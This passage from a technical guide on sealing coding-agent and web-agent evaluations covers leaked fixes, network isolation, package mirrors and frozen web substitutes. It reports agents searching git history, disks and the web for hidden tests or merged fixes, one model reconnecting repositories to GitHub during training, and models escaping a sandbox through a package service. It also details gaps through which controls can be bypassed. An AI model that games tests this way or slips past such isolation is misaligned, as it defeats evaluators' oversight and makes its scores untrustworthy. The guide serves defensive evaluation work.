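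The bug report may also contain the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found that 32.67% of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench involved a leaked solution. A report may describe the necessary change, or a maintainer's comment may link to the merged fix. Removing a link is usually harmless, but removing a user's own suggestion makes the report less like the ones programmers receive. A tester who wants to know whether agents can work out fixes themselves should leave out such tasks or score them separately.

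### Grading the reference solution and an empty submission

The tester should run both checks last, in the exact image the agent will use and with the network closed. If the reference solution passed before the cleanup but fails afterwards, the tester has probably deleted something the project needs. If an empty submission passes, the grader is giving credit for no work, as happened on some τ-bench tasks.

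A slightly less passive submission can reveal more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an audit of a large benchmark in which an agent that only repeated each task's instructions exposed real defects. Such an agent costs almost nothing to run, and any task it passes needs attention.

A task can pass these checks and still contain the answer. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the later commits and confirmed that the command an earlier agent had used no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After deleting that copy, they ran two models again. Neither found the protected material, and one attempt produced a legitimate solution. Running a few capable agents on the task and reading what they did is therefore a useful addition to the two grading checks.

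### Agents that keep looking for the answer

Cleaning the files can keep an agent from finding the answer, but the agent may still look for it. Gui tested this with 20 tasks from a private collection, covering Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and chose tasks hard enough to provoke shortcuts. The sandbox had no network connection, and Gui had removed later commits and unreferenced objects. Agents could read the code and propose a fix but couldn't change any files.

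Nine models each attempted every task three times, and nearly all of them looked for the answer at some point. They typically worked on the problem first, then searched for later commits when they got stuck. Some examined git's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests. On a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It looked there, tried the network and searched the disk, then went back to its own plan.

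Two easy tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label, drew no attempts from any model. Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the behaviour, but measures difficulty by how much a model's results vary between runs. A task that every model always fails would count as easy by that measure.

Gui's tables show whether a behaviour occurred in any of the three runs, but not how often. Some of the searches may also have been legitimate. One task concerned a fault in how FFmpeg finds an installed library, and Gui accepts that looking through the installed packages was ordinary work for that task.

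Gui recorded no other search by Claude Opus 4.8 and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That is hard to reconcile with Jain's audit, in which the same model often retrieved the fix. Jain's agents had web access and could edit files, and the tasks and prompts were different. Gui's result therefore shows only that Opus 4.8 rarely searched in Gui's setting.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found a similar pattern in *Shortcutting the Fix*, which tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual. They removed later commits and tags from the containers. With the network off and an ordinary prompt, the models still attempted shortcuts in 59% to 91% of runs, and a panel of AI judges rated the attempts successful in 24% to 34% of runs. The judges counted code rebuilt from a model's memory of its training data as a shortcut, and no cleanup can remove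 that memory. Gui treats this as honest work, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

When Ludwig and colleagues told the models to develop their own solutions, attempts in the sealed containers fell to between 9% and 14%. Scores stayed about the same or rose by up to two points, so the instruction didn't appear to make the models worse at the tasks.

Gui suspects that models learn to search during training, when an environment that leaks the answer rewards them for finding it. The transcripts can't establish this, but *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case. The developers trained the model on software tasks after removing the branches, the tags and the links to GitHub. Later in training, the model found new ways to get the fix, including reconnecting the repository to GitHub and downloading the project again. The developers then blocked commands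 that combined a link to the repository with a download tool, and found in manual checks that the behaviour had effectively stopped.

But the released model apparently still used locally available answers, since its score fell sharply when Gupta and colleagues removed the later commits. The block covered downloads, so it may never have discouraged the model from reading a fix already on the disk.

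## Blocking and filtering network traffic during a run

Cleaning the files does little good if the agent can download the answer during the run. A test has several network connections, some of which bypass the sandbox, so a tester who blocks only the sandbox's traffic may leave the agent able to reach the answer.

### The traffic paths in a test

Every test of a hosted model needs a connection to the model provider, and where that connection starts depends on where the harness runs. Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations, keeps the harness outside the sandbox. Inspect's *Sandboxing* explains that the code behind each tool runs in the main evaluation process, and only the commands it sends to the sandbox run in the container. The agent can therefore keep working while the container is completely offline.

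Harbor's *Network Policy* covers another setup, in which the tester installs an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code in the container itself. That container needs a connection to Anthropic's servers even if all other traffic is blocked.

The agent's commands can open further connections, either to the internet or to a package mirror, a server the tester runs to supply software packages in place of the public registries. The grader may also need to download things, and it often runs in a different container with different network rules. Some search tools run on the model provider's servers, so their web traffic doesn't pass through the tester's network.

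| Path | Where the connection starts | Does closing the sandbox stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to model provider | The harness | Only if the harness runs in the sandbox |
| Sandbox to internet | A command the agent runs | Yes |
| Sandbox to package mirror | A package installer in the sandbox | Yes, unless the tester makes an exception |
| Harness tools to internet | The evaluation process | No, if that process runs outside the sandbox |
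| Grader to its services | The grader's container or process | Only if the grader shares the sandbox |
| Provider's search tool to internet | The provider's servers | No |

Containers in the same test may also be able to reach each other. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the guide to METR's evaluation system Hawk, recommends disabling all networking for a container that holds hidden tests or reference solutions. The harness can still read and write files in that container through a separate control channel.

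### Search tools on the provider's servers

A provider's built-in web search runs on the provider's servers, not in the harness. The harness sends the provider the conversation and states that search is available. If the model asks for a search, the servers run it, give the model the results and return a reply that already draws on them. Anthropic describes this as a loop that runs on its servers.

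A firewall on the tester's side can't distinguish this from any other encrypted call to the model. So an agent in a container with no network access can still receive the text of the merged pull request and copy the fix into the right file. To prevent this, the tester has to disable the search tool as well as block the container's network access.

Testers who block an agent's network access can easily overlook its web search tool, because the two have separate settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs with network access off by default. But OpenAI also gives "cached" as the default setting for Codex's web search, and the tester has to change it to "disabled" to turn the tool off. Cached search uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live web, so the agent could still find the fix if a stored page contains it. A sample configuration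 in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* also sets the search mode and the network proxy separately.

Claude Desktop has a similar division when it runs through a third-party provider. According to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, the sandbox's allowlist controls the tool that opens web pages, but the provider runs the search tool. An agent that fails to open a page in a test may therefore still be able to search the web.

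In Inspect, an agent has a search tool only if the tester adds one. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* explains that the tool uses the model's built-in search unless the tester has set up an outside search company. With an outside company, the request starts from the evaluation process, so the container's network setting doesn't affect it either. Inspect also offers a code-execution tool that runs Python on the model provider's servers. Testers can set it to use their own sandbox instead, so that their network rules apply to the code.

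OpenAI's *Web search* says that the tester enables search for the company's models by listing it among the tools in each request, so leaving it off the list is usually enough to prevent searching. However, some special search models always search before they answer, so they are unsuitable for a sealed test. If a test allows limited searching, the tester can name up to 100 permitted or 100 forbidden domains and ask for a list of every address the search retrieved.

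Leaving search off the list is less secure when the harness and its access key are inside the sandbox, because an agent that can read the key could send its own request to the provider with search enabled. Hawk avoids this by making all model calls from a trusted process outside the sandbox and never giving the sandbox a key.

### What each control guarantees

| Control | What enforces it | What it guarantees | What stays open |
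|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model's willingness to follow it | Nothing | Every existing connection |
| Rule on commands | The agent harness | The harness refuses some commands | Anything a permitted command can do |
| Container without a network | The container software and operating system | Programs in the container have no network connection | Tools that run outside the container |
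| Network policy | The host machine or cluster | Connections go only to listed destinations | Everything at those destinations |
| Filtering proxy | A server outside the sandbox | Only permitted types of request pass | Whatever permitted requests can fetch or carry |

These guarantees assume that the software works as intended and that the agent can't change the settings.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to enforce the rules they state in their prompts, because an instruction alone does not block anything.

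The effect of a rule that restricts commands depends on the harness. *Evals that touch the network*, a guide for the coding-agent testing program agent-exam, compares three harnesses. In Claude Code, the tester can list permitted commands, such as those that start with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. OpenCode can block every shell command except those the tester lists. Codex has no such list, so the tester can only turn the network on or off for all commands.

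Permitted commands still connect to the real internet. An agent that may use `gh` can read any public pull request, including the one with the fix, and an agent that may run Python can download a page with a few lines of code. Rules about which commands an agent may run help prevent accidents, but they are a poor way to define what it can reach.

Removing the container's network is the simplest strong control, because there is no list of sites to get wrong. Inspect does this in the configuration it generates, with the line `network_mode: none`. But a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so a tester who adds a file just to give the container more memory could accidentally give it internet access too. Each custom file therefore needs the same line.

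A container without a network also offers little protection if the agent can control Docker. *FDE-Bench* reports that an audit of its own system found that an early version had exposed the grader's Docker control socket to the agent's processes. That configuration was replaced. Some agents need Docker because their task is to build containers. Docker's own sandboxes each run in a small virtual machine with a separate copy of the Docker engine, so the agent's containers stay inside the virtual machine.

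A network policy restricts where a container can connect. Harbor offers three modes, which allow all traffic, no traffic, or traffic to listed hosts only. The tester can use a different mode for each phase of a run, for example:

```
[environment]
network_mode = "public"

[agent]
network_mode = "allowlist"
allowed_hosts = ["api.anthropic.com"]

[verifier]
network_mode = "no-network"
```

Here the tester installs Claude Code with the network open, then limits the container to Anthropic's servers while the agent works, and closes the network for grading. Some of the systems that run Harbor's containers can't enforce every network mode. If a task specifies a mode the system doesn't support, Harbor rejects the trial instead of running it with a weaker policy.

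Harbor's lists contain hosts, not individual pages, so a tester who allows GitHub to get one library also allows access to the pull request with the fix.

A filtering proxy can be more specific because it examines each request. In Hawk's strict mode, the usual proxy accepts only requests that read from an allowed site and carry almost no data. As an exception, it lets agents copy a repository from GitHub but not upload changes. The tester can also limit requests to certain paths on a site, such as one organisation's repositories. The proxy logs the method, address and result of each request it passes on, although METR warns that the log can lose records.

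Even a read request can send information out, because the agent chooses the web address and can put text in it. METR points out that the proxy doesn't prevent this. The proxy also can't detect whether an allowed page contains the answer.

A proxy controls traffic only if programs can't bypass it. If the sandbox relies on a proxy setting alone, a program can ignore the setting and connect directly. Docker's *Network policies* describes an experimental feature that sends web traffic through a filtering proxy and blocks other kinds of outside connection. Blocking direct connections can also break ordinary tools. Under Hawk's proxy, for instance, Java programs that ignore the proxy settings can't reach even the allowed sites.

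### Refusing access by default

An allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it, makes the tester's mistakes easier to notice than a blocklist does. If the tester leaves a needed site off an allowlist, an installation fails and the error appears in the transcript, whereas if a blocklist omits a site with the answer, the agent passes and the score looks normal. Hawk therefore gives sandboxes no internet access unless someone asks for it, and Harbor treats an empty allowlist as a ban on all outside traffic.

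A list of forbidden sites has to include every place where the answer might be, and nobody can write a complete one. Jain describes an agent that found a copy of a SWE-bench page outside GitHub's main site, so blocking that site wouldn't have stopped it. In another transcript, an agent looked up the merged pull request through `api.github.com`, GitHub's separate address for programs, which a rule forbidding only the exact name `github.com` would miss.

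The same mistake does less harm in an allowlist. In Harbor, an entry for `example.com` doesn't cover `www.example.com`, so a tester who forgets the longer name blocks a useful page instead of exposing an answer. An allowlist can still be too broad if it uses wildcards, which permit every address under a name and may include sites the tester has never looked at. Hawk rejects wildcards in its strict lists, except for a single setting that opens the whole internet.

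Blocklists are more useful alongside another control than on their own. If a test needs the open web, a blocklist may be the best way available to exclude known answer pages.

### Controlling name lookup

Before a program can connect to `pypi.org`, it has to ask a name server for the site's numerical address. A sandbox that blocks web pages but allows unrestricted lookups still has a narrow connection to the outside, because a program can send information out in the names it looks up and receive information in the replies.

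Network settings differ in whether they block DNS lookups. On TensorLake, one of the cloud services that Harbor supports, the no-network mode blocks lookups along with all other traffic. The allowlist mode allows them because the sandbox needs them to find the listed hosts. A Hawk sandbox with no special settings can't reach the internet but can still contact the cluster's name server. Setting `network_mode: none` blocks that too. A tester who leaves a name server reachable should check whether it forwards queries to the internet.

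One solution is to do the real DNS lookup outside the sandbox. In some of Hawk's stricter configurations, the host machine answers the sandbox's DNS queries with placeholder addresses. When a program tries to connect, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the requested name against the allowlist and makes the real connection if the site is permitted. The sandbox never receives the site's real address.

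Name lookups can also cause an allowlist to admit or block the wrong sites. Beam, another service that Harbor supports, converts each listed name to IP addresses before it applies the rules. Several sites can share an address, so allowing one may also allow the others. If a listed site moves to a new address, the rule may block it. Checking the name at each connection avoids much of this problem. Hawk's proxy also refuses to connect if an allowed name resolves to a private address, since the request could reach the tester's internal systems.

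### Two complete designs

GameLogicBench can limit its container's outside connections to the model provider because each task comes with everything the agent needs. Che and colleagues give the agent a project made with the Godot game engine, written requirements, and a preview that reports broken rules. The agent can run the game and try different versions of the preview.

Grading happens in a separate container that has no network access and receives a copy of the agent's files and a fixed version of the grading program. This program runs the game in situations the agent hasn't seen and checks the rules at every simulation step. It doesn't use a language model, so it needs no connection to a provider. The same submission, situation and random seed always give the same verdict. Because the containers are separate, the agent can't access the grading program, and any process it left running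 can't interfere with grading.

The prompt in sealed runs includes a warning that web searches will fail, but the container's network rules can't block searches that run on the provider's servers. Anyone who copies the design with a harness that offers a server-side search tool should disable that tool separately.

FDE-Bench has to allow more network access because its agents need to download images and packages. Each run gets its own Docker engine and a container for the agent's commands, both on an internal network. Outside traffic must pass through a proxy that logs it and permits access to registries including those for Debian, Alpine, Python and Rust. In their audit, the developers found that agents had reached PyPI, the public Python package registry, and that the proxy had blocked attempts to reach GitHub.

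When the agent submits its work, the harness collects only the configuration files the task requires and shuts down the agent's environment. It then rebuilds the system from those files and clean copies of everything else, and tests it. The agent gets no credit for a program it started by hand unless the submitted files start it again.

The grader's builds had unrestricted network access, so a submitted build file could download something from GitHub during grading that the proxy would have blocked while the agent was working. This is less serious than giving the agent open access, because the agent never sees what the grader downloads and the tasks use original applications with no public predecessor. But a submission could still pass with material that the rules were supposed to exclude. Using the same proxy for the agent and the grader would prevent this.

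The grader's connections can also cause a failure that the agent had little reason to expect. In one FDE-Bench task, the grader built the submitted image and then tried to fetch it from a registry, a step the instructions didn't mention. Claude Sonnet 5's submission failed at that step and scored zero, although six other models got past it. Dropping the task would change each model's overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

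### Package mirrors

A package mirror is the hardest of these connections to control, because the agent may have a good reason to use it, but it may also contain the answer. Installing the packages beforehand avoids the problem, but is unsuitable if the test measures how agents choose software. In that case, the mirror's contents need as much care as the files in the sandbox.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library for contacting websites. If the package mirror stays in sync with the public registry, the agent can download a later release, unpack it without installing it, and compare it with the broken code. Blocking newer versions of the package called `requests` may not be enough, because Debian distributes the library under another name and pip contains its own copy.

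Freezing the whole mirror at a date before the fix became public removes most of these copies. If the task needs newer tools, the tester can allow individual later packages after checking that they don't contain the fix. A frozen mirror also gives every model the same choice of software, even if the tests are months apart.

One run may also change what a later run finds. METR notes that its network rules don't by themselves stop an agent from uploading data to an allowed package index, which is why the read-only rule in Hawk's proxy matters. If an agent can publish a package on a shared mirror, a later agent can download it. The package might contain a solution or be a broken version that makes the later agent fail.

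A mirror can change even if agents can't upload anything. Many mirrors are caches, which fetch a package from the public registry the first time someone requests it and keep a copy. The first run's requests determine which copies later runs receive. To prevent this, the tester can fill the mirror before the test and disconnect it from the public registry.

Shared state also makes a score less certain than it appears. Suppose there are n runs whose results each have variance σ², and every pair of results has correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is

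variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 independent runs and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If the correlation between runs is only 0.05, the standard error rises to about 12 points, and the 100 runs provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. The average may also be wrong in a way that more runs won't fix, since later runs may have help that the earlier ones lacked.

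Agents could also escape the sandbox through a shared package service. OpenAI (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) report that in security tests in July 2026, the company's models escaped a sandbox that relied on such a service, communicated through unauthorised channels, and looked for test solutions on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Testers should therefore secure the package service as carefully as the sandbox and isolate it from systems that agents shouldn't reach.

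For most tests that need a mirror, the following arrangement is reasonable:

1. Run a few trial attempts to find out which packages agents ask for.
2. Download those packages and everything they depend on, and record the hash of each file.
3. Remove later releases of the project under repair and any other packages that contain them.
4. Serve the files read-only, with no connection to the public registries.
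5. Give each run its own copy of the mirror, or use a shared server that stores nothing a run sends.
6. Keep the contents the same until every model has finished.

If the tester discovers halfway through the test that agents need a missing package, adding it would give the remaining runs an advantage. The tester should either leave it out or add it and repeat the earlier runs.

The same rule applies to other places where runs could leave information, such as shared folders. Inspect gives each task attempt its own sandbox and, by default, blocks Docker containers from writing to folders on the host. Its documentation warns that an agent with write access could change the configuration of later runs.

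Some tasks depend on a live service that the tester can't copy. For these, agent-exam can limit how many attempts use the service at once, and a limit of one stops attempts from interfering with each other while they run. But the limit doesn't apply across separate test runs, so two people testing at the same time can still interfere with each other. The limit also doesn't undo changes left by earlier attempts, so the tester has to reset the service or provide a new account before each attempt.

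## Testing agents whose task requires the web

Testers can't simply cut off an agent's web access when its task is to search or browse. For example, an agent needs pages to search for answers to hard questions, or travel sites to book trips. But the live web may contain the benchmark's answers, and it changes between runs. Testers have measured both problems and built several substitutes for the live web that agents can search or browse.

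### Benchmark answers in search results

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks and logged every web address the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any of those addresses belonged to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. About 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), written by experts in many fields, were contaminated. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

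The researchers reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall HLE score (0.034 × 15). But small gaps can matter on a leaderboard. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points on HLE.

The leaks came from copies other users had uploaded. HLE and GPQA are available on Hugging Face only on request, and each contains a canary string, a unique marker that helps AI developers keep the text out of training data. Some users had removed the marker from the open copies they uploaded. Even an intact marker wouldn't stop an agent from reading the page during a test.

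Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release. On HLE and SimpleQA, scores were lower than with ordinary search but still well above those with no search. Later pages therefore helped the agents, though some may have been useful sources rather than leaks. A date filter is an easy way to partly control live searches, but Perplexity's filter relies on the dates that pages supply, so undated pages can get through.

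Checking for one site misses answers posted elsewhere. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the content of every page that the open-source agent Tongyi Deep Research visited during six medical benchmarks, and defined three grades of leakage. The table shows the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, according to what it found.

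| Grade | What the agent finds | Accuracy on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to a dataset or exam site | 84.4% |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | 61.7% |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | 97.5% (90.2% if it also found the question's context separately) |

The agent's overall accuracy was 87.3%, so finding only the metadata or the context was not associated with higher scores. The questions where this happened may have been harder, which would have made the agent search longer and come across more of these pages. The number of visits to dataset sites is therefore a poor measure of score inflation.

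Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 HLE questions. That matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 (24.8%) and on the 77 that showed no leakage of any grade (20.8%). But the two accuracies are for different sets of questions, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could raise its accuracy by at most two points.

The results on MedMCQA are more concerning, because the agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right. Without the leaks, it might have got 72% of them right, its score on the benchmark with search turned off, or 85%, its accuracy on the other questions. On those assumptions, the leaks added between two and five points to its overall score.

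Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, answered 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing exam questions. For 60 of them, it visited pages that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. As with copied bug fixes, the agent could have answered most of the 60 without those pages.

Leakage also depends on which sources an agent searches. Valyu Deep Research had no answer leaks on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it appears to favour curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers. The page containing the answer may be the paper behind the question, which is a fair source if the test is meant to measure search ability.

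Rerunning the affected questions is a more direct way to measure the effect. When Anthropic improved its checks on Claude Opus 4.6's results, it found 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent run of BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions with hard-to-find answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight right again, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked three more solutions wrong without rerunning the questions, which may have lowered that score slightly too much.

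Testing can add material to the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on a post by Anthropic, explains that some commercial sites turn search queries into lasting public pages, so later agents can find searches from earlier BrowseComp runs. If each run can create new pages, a list of forbidden sites will always be somewhat out of date.

### How quickly live tasks expire

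Tasks on real websites can quickly stop working. Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 such sites, and *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two later checks of them. WebCanvas found that 12% of the tasks it sampled had expired within a year, and Online-Mind2Web found that nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years. At a steady 12% a year, only about 23% would expire in two years, so the two checks probably used different samples or different definitions of an expired task.

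Expired tasks can lower a score without any change in the agent, as happened with the broken OSWorld tasks. Even at the 12% rate, an agent that solves 60% of the working tasks would score 52.8% overall. The tester can check every task before a run and remove the broken ones, but the remaining set may be easier or harder than the original. The correct answer to a working task can also change, which a check that only loads the page would miss.

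### Searching a fixed collection of documents

Testers can avoid drift by storing the material the agent will need. The methods differ in what happens when the agent requests something that wasn't stored.

| Substitute | Response to a request for something not stored | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed document collection | The closest documents, whether or not they help | Research questions |
| Recorded pages | An error, or the live page if the tester allows it | Known routes through real sites |
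| Self-hosted site | Usually an ordinary page with no results | Forms, accounts and bookings |
| Generated site | Nothing, because the page or feature doesn't exist | Large numbers of small tasks |
| Several designs of one site | The same missing content in every design | Checking whether an agent copes with redesigns |

A document collection is the simplest substitute for the web in a test of research. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one with 100,195 documents for *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Student annotators checked the pages, replaced some, and confirmed that a person could answer the question from them, which left 830 questions. To make searching difficult, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google, and added the results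 as distractors.

During a test, the agent sends a query to a retriever, a program that ranks the stored documents. The agent receives the beginning of each of the five highest-ranked documents and can then search again. An agent tested next year will search the same documents.

The retriever has a large effect on scores. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings. It scored 59.9% with Google's live search and 26.2% with no search. The retriever can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 but lost by 7.5 points with the Qwen retriever. The tester therefore has to use the same retriever, as well as the same documents, in every run.

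A missing document is hard for the agent to notice because the retriever still returns five results. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested the effect of missing documents by removing every document that supported the answers in BrowseComp-Plus. Six models, with four attempts at each question, then solved an average of 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool.

The prompts may explain part of this gap. The prompt for models without search told them to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. Even so, missing documents in the collection could make a good agent look very poor.

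Testers can check a document collection for gaps by giving a model all the supporting documents. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, which answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Annotators reviewed the rest and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. This check doesn't show that the collection covers every reasonable route to an answer. Because o3 suggested the first set of pages, the collection may also suit agents that search like o3.

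### Replaying recorded pages

A fixed collection reduces the web to text, so it can't test whether an agent can fill in a form or use a menu. Recorded pages keep more of a site's appearance and behaviour. A recording program sits between the browser and the web and saves each request with its reply. During the test, a replay server looks up each new request and returns the saved reply.

Replay works well for requests that someone has recorded, but the agent may make others. If it chooses a different date in a search form, for example, it sends a new request that has no saved reply. The lookup can fail even for a recorded page if the address includes the current time or a session code, so the tester may need to configure the server to ignore those parts.

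If the server passes requests that aren't in the recording to the live web, the run is no longer sealed. If it returns an error, the agent may conclude that the site is broken and give up. For a sealed test, it is usually better to return an error saying that the page is unavailable, and to log every such request. Frequent errors on one task suggest that the recording covers too little to test that task fairly.

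In Mind2Web, agents see saved pages and predict one action at a time, so they never need a page that wasn't recorded. But the test can't measure whether an agent would recover from a mistake or finish the task another way.

### Self-hosted and generated sites

A self-hosted site is a working web application, with its own database, that the tester runs. It can respond to combinations of clicks and searches that nobody recorded. The WebArena benchmark uses this method for its 812 tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Google Flights and Airbnb, with 300 tasks.

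Each application in WebArena-Pro runs in a container with prepared data and returns to its starting state before every task. Kerboua and colleagues report that in the original WebArena, changes made during one task carry over to the next. An agent that deletes a customer's record could therefore make a later task impossible.

A copy of a web service usually still works when an agent requests something unexpected, but it may lack the data to answer correctly. A search for a flight missing from that data returns an empty page, and the agent may reasonably conclude that no such flight exists. Copies also leave out some features of the real services, so an agent that knows the original may look for a button that isn't there.

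Building these applications takes a lot of work, which Yuan and colleagues' WebForge automates with four AI agents. The first plans a task, and the second builds a small website for it. The third improves the site and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays, which many self-hosted sites lack. The fourth checks that the task can be solved by following the planned solution in a real browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check.

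Each WebForge site is a set of files that opens in a browser without a server. The agent that builds the site has to make every navigation link lead to a real page, so dead links should be rare, but anything outside the site's plan doesn't exist. The files also have to contain whatever the site needs to reveal or check the answer, so the developers encrypt the data and obscure the code to stop agents from reading the answer in the files. This is weaker than keeping the answers on a separate machine, because an agent that can inspect the files might work out how the browser decrypts the data.

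A frozen site also tests agents on only one design. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) provides an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs, most of them based on different periods of the web. The content and the 231 task goals are the same in every design, although older designs may lack features such as a table of contents. A change in score between designs therefore reflects the design or chance.

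The effect was large for models that worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the designs. When it read the page's code instead, the range was 20.4% to 27.8%. With labelled screenshots, Gemma-3 12B beat Qwen on the first three designs and lost on the last three. These are small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive, but the result shows that a ranking from one frozen site may change if the site is redesigned.

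### When the model already knows the answers

The main objection to frozen material is that models can learn it in training. In the *LiveBrowseComp* study, models without tools solved about 20% to 45% of BrowseComp questions in four attempts. Some may have been trained on the questions. Chen and colleagues suspect this of o3 and GPT-5, which scored about 20% and 26% without search, while most other models they tested scored below 5%. A model can also have learned the facts without being trained on the question.

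An agent that already knows relevant facts can use search to check a guess instead of finding the answer from scratch. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model examined, that information came from the model's own reasoning, not from a page it had read, in more than half of the queries. Checking an informed guess is a sensible way to search and helps users, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the agent can find something it doesn't know.

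The study's new benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The questions involve obscure events, such as minor film releases and newly disclosed security holes. Reviewers rejected a question if they could replace all the recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, according to the paper. Its results table shows a wider and slightly lower range of drops, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with nine of the 11 models between 27 and 36.

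The new questions don't seem much harder for people, since a separate group solved 31% of those they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. This supports the view that memory had raised the models' BrowseComp scores. But all the models used the same search service, and the paper says the service's coverage could affect the results. If the service is slow to add obscure new pages, that explains some of the fall in scores.

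The evidence that rankings change is weaker. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which is also frozen, was 0.87. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculating from the published scores gives a correlation of about 0.77 for all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2.

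### Fresh questions or exact repetition

Fresh questions are new to models only for a while. LiveBrowseComp is available on Hugging Face, where an agent with open search might find it, and later models may learn the facts in training. Its developers keep archived versions so that others can rerun the same questions, but they may not be new to a model trained next year. Replacing the questions solves this problem, but a change in score may then come from the new questions rather than the models.

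One compromise is to write questions in dated batches. The tester saves the supporting pages for each batch, tests all the models on that batch within a few days, and then writes the next one. Running at least one earlier model on every new batch shows how much the difficulty has changed.

If an earlier model scores 40% on the spring batch and 34% on the autumn one, the tester should compare a new model's autumn score with the 34%. The tester should also run both models without search, in case the new model's training included some of the autumn facts.

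This allows fair comparisons within a batch and rough ones between batches. Testers can still repeat a batch exactly using the saved pages, but the repeat gradually becomes a test of memory as new models learn the material. A tester who mainly wants to check whether a change to the harness helped can keep using an old batch with the same model, because that model's knowledge stays fixed.

### Choosing a substitute for a travel-booking test

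Suppose a travel company wants to know which agent is best at finding and booking trips that meet a customer's requirements. A self-hosted site is the best main test because it can handle different searches and store the booking. A document collection can't take bookings. Recorded pages can reproduce a real airline's site, but they fail when an agent tries a date nobody recorded.

WebArena-Pro is a starting point, with one application for flights and another for lodging. Some of its graders query a site's database, for example to check whether a booking exists, so an agent can't pass that check just by claiming to have finished. However, the benchmark has only 26 travel tasks. The best agent solved 15 and the next-best 14, which is too small a difference to choose between the two agents. The company would need to write more tasks, preferably based on requests from its own customers.

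The database must cover reasonable alternatives as well as the correct booking. If a customer can leave on any of three dates and use either of two airports at each end, the site needs believable results for 12 combinations. As with a package mirror, the tester can use trial runs to find and fill gaps, then keep the data fixed until every agent has finished.

One WebArena-Pro task asks for the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles on 15 June 2026. That date has passed, so an agent that checks the calendar could reasonably object. Testers should state the date on which a task takes place and set the sandbox's clock to match. Adding pop-ups and a second page design would also make the test less dependent on a single, uncluttered website design.

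The company should also run a small live sample to see whether the agents rank in the same order on real sites. The sample should include more than a few sites, because results from only a few can be misleading. Yuan and colleagues cite an agent, Browser Use, that reportedly scored about 90% on WebVoyager, which has 15 live sites, but 30% on a test with 136.

In the live sample, each agent should stop before entering personal details or paying. Fares change quickly, so all the agents should attempt a task at about the same time, and a person should look up the correct answer then. For a fair comparison, the self-hosted test needs separate scores for choosing the right trip and completing the booking.

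Here are some invented results for choosing the right trip:

| Agent | Self-hosted, 200 tasks | Live, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
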